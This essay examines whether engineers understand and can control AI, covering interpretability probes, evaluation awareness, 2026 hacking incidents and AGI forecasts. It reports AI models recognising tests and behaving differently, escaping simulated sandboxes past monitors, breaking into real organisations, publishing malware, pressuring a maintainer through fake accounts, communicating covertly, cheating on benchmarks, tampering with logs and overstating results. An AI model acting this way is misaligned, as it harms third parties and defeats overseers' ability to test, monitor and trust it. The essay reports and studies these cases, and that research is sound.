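The team compared features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers set the weights and the constant b by training the probe on prompts already labeled "harmful" or "harmless", which gives them a way to sort prompts but not an explanation of them.

Smith and colleagues used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 of a different kind for the hardest test. Some harmful prompts in that test came with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The researchers measured the chance that a random harmful prompt would score higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

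The linear probe scored 0.999. A classifier that used only one feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, since a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They also trained a probe on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had discarded something relevant.

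Features were more useful for checking the data. They showed that only the harmless prompts included questions, which would have given any classifier a misleading shortcut. The team corrected this before the comparison. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from using simple methods to look for such flaws.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not beat a probe at sorting prompts, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the features were real. The objection is fair, but Marks also accepted that when an obvious method that doesn't use interpretability does a job better, people need interpretability less than they thought.

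In August 2026 Marks and three colleagues published a more direct test of whether readings provide explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) examined whether readings help to predict how a model would respond to a different prompt. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they were hardly hostile to the method.

In one example, researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain a piece of computer code, and it gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When they changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

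The researchers collected 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, given either the conversation alone or the conversation plus readings from one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations.

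None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. The researchers got the same result with a Qwen model in place of Gemma, and with OpenAI and Google models in place of Opus. The readings nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's readings explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims.

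The test excluded tools that alter activations, because altering them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting it. Its results are therefore not evidence against the swaps that gave the most convincing results in the previous section.

Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 replied to English prompts in Russian. Researchers had used a reading to find the cause, which was badly translated training data. Karvonen's team described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. One model put the faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. The reading was useful, but the researchers could probably have thought of the cause without it.

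Anthropic has had more success with an auditing game. Its researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor that could not see the training data found the motive less than 3 per cent of the time without a natural language autoencoder, and still only 12 to 15 per cent of the time with one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such games are easier than ordinary cases because a planted quirk shows up as something unrelated to the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, along with many other things a reading could mention.

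### A change of aims

The Google DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results on harmful prompts and similar disappointments elsewhere. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". Rob Wiblin wrote in his introduction to the interview that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

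Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team would stop trying to reverse engineer whole networks and work on problems that matter directly for making AGI go well. The team would measure progress by whether a method succeeds at a task, rather than by how well it reconstructs activations.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in a set of tests had fallen to 0 per cent, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which the researchers could use without knowing much about how the model recognised a test.

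The team does not rule out complete reverse engineering, but considers it far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders still make sizeable errors, which show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the disabled part did. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, which makes the process much harder to trace.

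Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes the danger seriously, and his center published the 2023 statement on extinction. But he thinks mechanistic interpretability has the wrong goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) blame the field's lack of results on a "flawed foundational assumption" that people can understand a complex system by reducing it to small mechanisms. They would rather study the system's larger patterns, much as weather forecasters predict rain without following individual molecules of air.

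Hendrycks and Hiscott overstate their case when they write that the field has "failed to provide insight into AI behavior". Two months earlier, Anthropic had shown that Claude prepared a rhyme before it began the line. Their argument is stronger against the hope of a complete explanation than against partial ones. Some of the most useful recent tools also work roughly as they recommend. For example, researchers could use the pattern that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 without tracing the mechanism behind it.

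In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Eric Ho is more hopeful about complexity. He points out that biologists have learned a great deal from imperfect measurements, whereas AI researchers can record everything in a network and repeat any experiment. He also guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time, so the approach had hardly been tried. He wants developers to shape models as carefully as a gardener shapes a bonsai, though he adds that "success is not guaranteed".

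Complete access helps, but researchers already had it when the methods described above fell short. The small size of the field is a better reason to expect progress.

Marks's defence is more modest. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a rough version, and thinks that if the field is ever going to be useful, rough methods should be useful already. He and Nanda therefore agree more than the talk of a change of direction suggests, and differ mainly over where rough methods will help. Marks thinks most of their value lies in supervising a model's reasoning when no labelled examples isolate the problem, so nobody could train a probe.

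### Progress on the open problems

In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues named five practical goals for the field: monitoring models for dangerous reasoning, changing their mechanisms, predicting their behaviour, improving how they are built and run, and extracting knowledge from them. They thought most of these were still a long way off.

Monitoring has advanced the most. During testing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the descriptions of its activations called the removal an attempt to avoid detection. Their own experiments with essays and old books are a small step towards extracting knowledge.

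Prediction has improved much less, as the results from Karvonen and colleagues show. Bazzani and Mossing had similar difficulty telling whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Neither their improvements to the autoencoder nor training beyond the first 100 rounds helped.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes a different approach to changing a model's mechanisms, breaking down its weights instead of its activations, and includes an experiment in editing a model. The researchers studied models they had trained themselves, so it is not yet known whether the method will work on a commercial one.

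Sharkey and colleagues also complained that methods for dividing a network into parts lacked a solid theory. That problem is still open. Smith and colleagues are not even sure that a network has one true set of concepts to find.

### Which parts of the claim are true

Whether "engineers do not understand AI" is true depends on which of the four kinds of understanding it refers to.

| Kind of understanding | Is the claim true? | What engineers know |
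|---|---|---|
| The architecture and training procedure | No | They wrote both, though they often cannot say why training produced a particular result |
| How performance will change with size and data | Partly | They can forecast a model's average error in predicting text, but forecast particular abilities poorly |
| The mechanisms inside a trained model | Yes, for large models | They have explained a few tiny networks almost completely, and fragments of large ones |
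| Why a model gave a particular answer, or what it will do next | Mostly | They can find the causes of some answers, but cannot reliably predict new ones |

The third answer matters most for the danger view, and new tools have not changed it. Researchers can now read much more of a large model than they could in 2024, but they cannot tell how much of what matters they are missing.

Engineers can sometimes find out why a model gave an answer without looking inside it, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma's mistake. An AI agent ran the experiments, and a full investigation costs one or two dollars. This method can identify what in the prompt made the difference, but not how the model got from those words to the wrong answer. It works best for frequent behaviour with a clear cause, and the researchers warn that many of its explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

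## Whether control requires understanding

Engineers cannot read most of what happens inside a large model, but that would matter less if they could control it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control a system by limiting and testing it, as regulators do with some medicines. Sam Altman pointed out in Geneva that people also trust one another without reading one another's neurons. Whether these comparisons hold for AI depends on what makes it safe to use those medicines and trust other people without fully understanding how they work.

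### Medicines, aircraft and other people

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. The Wright brothers chose their wings by testing small models in a wind tunnel. They flew in 1903, some fifteen years before Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that could predict the lift of a real wing.

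Nobody needed a complete explanation in these cases, but other conditions had to hold. Aspirin is the same molecule now as in 1899, so a century of experience with it still applies. Doctors and engineers could repeat their trials, and a crash or a bad reaction harmed a limited number of people before investigators learned from it. A pill or a wing also behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, engineers put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. They could trust the result because metal cracks in a tank for the same reasons it cracks in flight.

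But trials cover only what somebody thinks to test. Nobody had properly tested thalidomide in pregnancy when companies began selling it as a safe sedative in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children.

AI meets some of these conditions. A finished model's weights stay fixed, and testers can run it thousands of times a day, which no drug company can do with patients. But developers replace their models every few months, so a good safety record soon applies only to an outdated model. The harm a failure can do also depends on what the model has access to. A chatbot that gives one person bad advice does limited harm, but a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and any fault left by training will be in all of them.

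AI most clearly fails the condition about tests, which a machine can fail without having a mind. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept passing the official test however often it was repeated. Investigators could look for the software in the code because Volkswagen's engineers had written it, but if a model picks up a similar habit in training, there is no such code to find.

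People also behave better when they know someone is watching, so Altman's comparison is closer than the ones with pills and wings, but less reassuring than he suggested. A bank counts the money and limits what any one cashier can take, rather than relying on interviews. A dishonest cashier also can't make copies of himself, as an AI system might be able to.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models which records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real users. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76 per cent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's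 older models in the study.

This ability doesn't show how often a model thinks about tests without prompting. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines leading models before release, published evidence on that question. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

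The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Unwritten reasoning matters because the monitor, often another AI model, may rely on the reasoning that a model writes down.

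The institute also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

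A simple calculation shows how recognition could distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs that it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If s is the share of runs in which it suspects a test, testers will see

observed rate = (1 − s) × 10%

If s is 0.96, they will see misbehaviour in 0.4 per cent of runs, a twenty-fifth of the 10 per cent rate in real use. More runs would make the 0.4 per cent figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 10 per cent. The example is extreme, since Mythos 5.2 may have considered whether it was being tested and decided it was not, and a model may behave the same way whatever it suspects.

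Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), by the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen, compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of speed might ignore a warning that it would respect at work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

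When a model recognises that it is being tested, testers are left unsure which way their results are wrong, though recognition alone doesn't show that the model is hiding something. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that models under test had attacked real organisations. Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same partner company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and was to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. But the partner had left a working internet connection by mistake.

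Four Claude models entered real systems, in seven runs between them:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most later reruns it carried on.
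- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July Anthropic described the first three cases it found as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them. It instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

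The July attack by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei later cited as a reason to slow down, was larger. Its main victim was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had set its agents very difficult hacking exercises, with no internet access and no permission to communicate with one another. The agents nevertheless left messages for one another in a shared software store, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of solutions to their exercises. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

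Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. They had read online that the answer alone would not be enough to pass, but OpenAI's version of the exercise did not have that rule, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and identifies four causes: cheating that training had rewarded, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

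Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research independently examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and some tried to tamper with logs. In this respect they went further than the Claude models in Anthropic's four cases. According to Platformer, three people did the investigation in six days, so they may not have found everything.

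In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise against a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it offered malicious code to a volunteer software maintainer, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

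### Agents or tools

People made mistakes in all these cases, and on one reading those mistakes fully explain what happened. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards and asked the models to hack. Anthropic's partner left a connection open. An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". After Anthropic's first disclosure, McKerchar wrote in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the lessons were the same. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* said that neither company's models would have attacked anyone without prompting, and one joked that Anthropic was boasting.

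Others stress what the systems did with the opportunity. OpenAI's account describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. On this reading, the systems were agents that overrode limits to finish a task.

The two readings differ on what should happen when someone corrects the mistake. If a model attacks a real company only because its instructions misled it, accurate information should stop it. Anthropic tested this by rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, as expected on the tool reading, but Mythos 5 did not. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually carried on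 until the evidence was unambiguous.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did something similar for the British incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They paused a simulated copy of the exercise just before the attack and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked every time they let it continue. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

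Most of the seven models in that experiment showed the same mismatch between what they said and what they did, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Some of the other models may also have sensed that they were in a simulation. But Mythos 5 had already attacked a real maintainer, so its behaviour in the simulation was at least consistent with what it had done outside it.

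These experiments count against the view that the systems were merely misinformed tools, but they give little evidence of the most frightening kind of agent, one with lasting aims of its own. The models were pursuing tasks that people had set, and some Claude models tried to stop, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to keep running. The closest thing to instrumental convergence was in the OpenAI incident, where some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Sorting systems into tools and agents therefore works poorly, because a system can have only the purposes its users give it and still pursue them past limits those users meant it to respect.

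The incidents also test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that badly behaved systems will fail in small jobs and their makers will then redesign them. OpenAI did isolate the model mainly responsible, which it had never planned to release. But the failure was not small for Hugging Face, and it happened during testing that was supposed to reveal such problems safely.

Better barriers would have prevented some of these incidents without any progress in interpretability. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is harder to say of the OpenAI incident, because the agents got past the company's barriers. Monitors can help when barriers fail. Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. Another type, which reviews a model's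 written reasoning afterwards, missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it classed everything as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Newer models did much better when Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that they were in a simulation. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

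Recent Claude models also differ in how often they cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. No company can fully explain how its models work, so the improvements from one model to the next suggest that developers can change at least some behaviour without such an explanation.

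It is less clear what they have changed. Anthropic thinks new training exercises reduced the biased reasoning, and has some evidence for this. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a later model, Opus 5.5, may have improved partly because it suspected more often that its alignment was being tested, and that suspicion generally led it not to attack. Both explanations could be partly right, though XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as a disagreement between the two organisations.

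A small experiment by peralice shows why the question matters. Given a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The newer model cheated less even without the line, but the line changed its behaviour far more. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

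Researchers can separate these explanations without understanding the whole model if they know whether it recognised a test and what it would have done otherwise. Activations can provide some evidence of both. Anthropic looked for such evidence in Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of its automated audits, internal readings linked recognition of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this recognition made those choices better or worse. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the newer models' better behaviour in tests would carry over to real use.

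## Where the technology is heading

Whether today's methods of control will be enough depends partly on how capable AI becomes and how soon. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to the accompanying report, AGI has no formal definition or agreed test, so the respondents may have meant different things by the term.

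The question was about a method, not a date. Someone who thinks bigger networks and more data won't be enough could still expect a researcher to find what is missing within five years. The phrase "current approaches" has also become harder to interpret. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that was a current approach or a new one.

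### Dates from an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth round, from April and May 2026, which asked when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It had to do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that transformed mathematics and programming but was mediocre at negotiation would not qualify.

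The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier. People quoting the date can easily omit that condition. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20 per cent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Medians of separate answers do not combine exactly, but by this rough estimate AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s.

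Strictly, the panellists were predicting whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. This gives the question an answer even though there is no agreed test for AGI. But if people raise their standards as machines improve, the panel may recognise AGI late or never.

A similar question in the first round, in the summer of 2025, caused a dispute. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match. On average they expected 23 per cent to choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a share of the vote is not a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that she will win. The institute changed the wording, but one of the report's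 authors still defended treating the answers as probabilities that a scenario would fit best. The eighth round's question about AGI avoided this confusion by asking for the probability of a majority.

Critics also thought the "slow" scenario was too fast. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The same author replied that some people believed AI had already reached that level.

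Between the first and eighth rounds, experts and superforecasters both came to expect a slightly larger impact from AI by 2040. The panel used a ten-point scale on which 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15 per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, while 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a point.

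### Progress in hours of human work

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and runs AI agents on the same ones. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success, p, from the time t that a person needs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t

Here a and b are constants that METR estimates for each agent. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and its 80 per cent horizon is the value at which p is 0.8. If doubling the length of a task halves an agent's odds of success, an agent with even odds on eight-hour tasks has odds of 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, on two-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is then eight hours and its 80 per cent horizon is two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time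 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, and that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over every job.

When LEAP's eighth round opened on 20 April, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the year-end forecast.

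The models then began to exceed the range of the test, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. According to Research & Development World, the 50 per cent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

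In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is probably for 50 per cent reliability, so it can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecast. But a projection that assumes the 80 per cent horizon has grown at the same rate since May puts it at about 12 hours now, more than three times what the median expert expected.

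The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

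A greater doubt is whether the test resembles ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares its results with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. One extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best model an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. Critics replied that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

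Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If both figures are right, length is a poor guide to how hard real work is for AI. METR's explanation is that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an employee relies on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of the project.

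### How earlier forecasts have fared

Sceptics have done badly at predicting what language models could never do. In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun said that no model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT was answering such questions within about a year. LeCun's broader point about physical skill has held up better, since answering questions about a table correctly does not enable a robot to clear one.

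The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more careful prediction in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. He would lose only if AI managed three of the five. One was converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. AI systems now do this for difficult new proofs, so Marcus will probably lose on that item. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which still looks hard.

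Marcus was right about a shorter deadline when he predicted in January 2025 that AGI would not arrive that year. A few weeks earlier, Musk had written that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not.

Some people who follow the field closely also overestimated how fast it would progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly compelling reasons to expect very fast progress, which might have meant a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

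*AI 2027* offers the most detailed test, because it made many numerical predictions. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The actual figure was 74.5 per cent. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, which the company slightly exceeded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concluded that the things they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75 per cent. At that pace, a change that the scenario expected in 12 months would take 16. This is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo were marking their own work, but they published the calculations.

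Their forecasts have since moved more than once. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", a system that an AI company would rather keep than all its human programmers, had slipped to late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that date forward to mid-2028, partly because recent models had done better than expected. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of something similar by 2039 at about 20 per cent.

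The November revision was mainly a response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Even the group's most aggressive model had given AI less than a 4 per cent chance of having such a large effect by then. Either the model or the estimate could be wrong, and outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic had METR remove important evidence from the published report. It is too early to judge the accuracy of the new forecast.

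Experts with more moderate views have often predicted too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in a late-2025 round of LEAP, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the round closed. The set had only 15 problems, so that score meant solving 5 of them, but experts had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

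Even forecasters who extrapolated from a recent trend could underestimate how quickly models would improve. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that by 2028 models might be able to solve, without writing out any reasoning, problems that take people 7 minutes, and that they would not reach 30-minute problems until the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

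### Famous proofs and ordinary research

The forecasting record is most one-sided in mathematics. In their first round, LEAP's experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and the most sceptical quarter of them put the chance at 30 per cent or less. The problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

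A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof contradicts the sceptical claim that language models only rearrange what people have already worked out.

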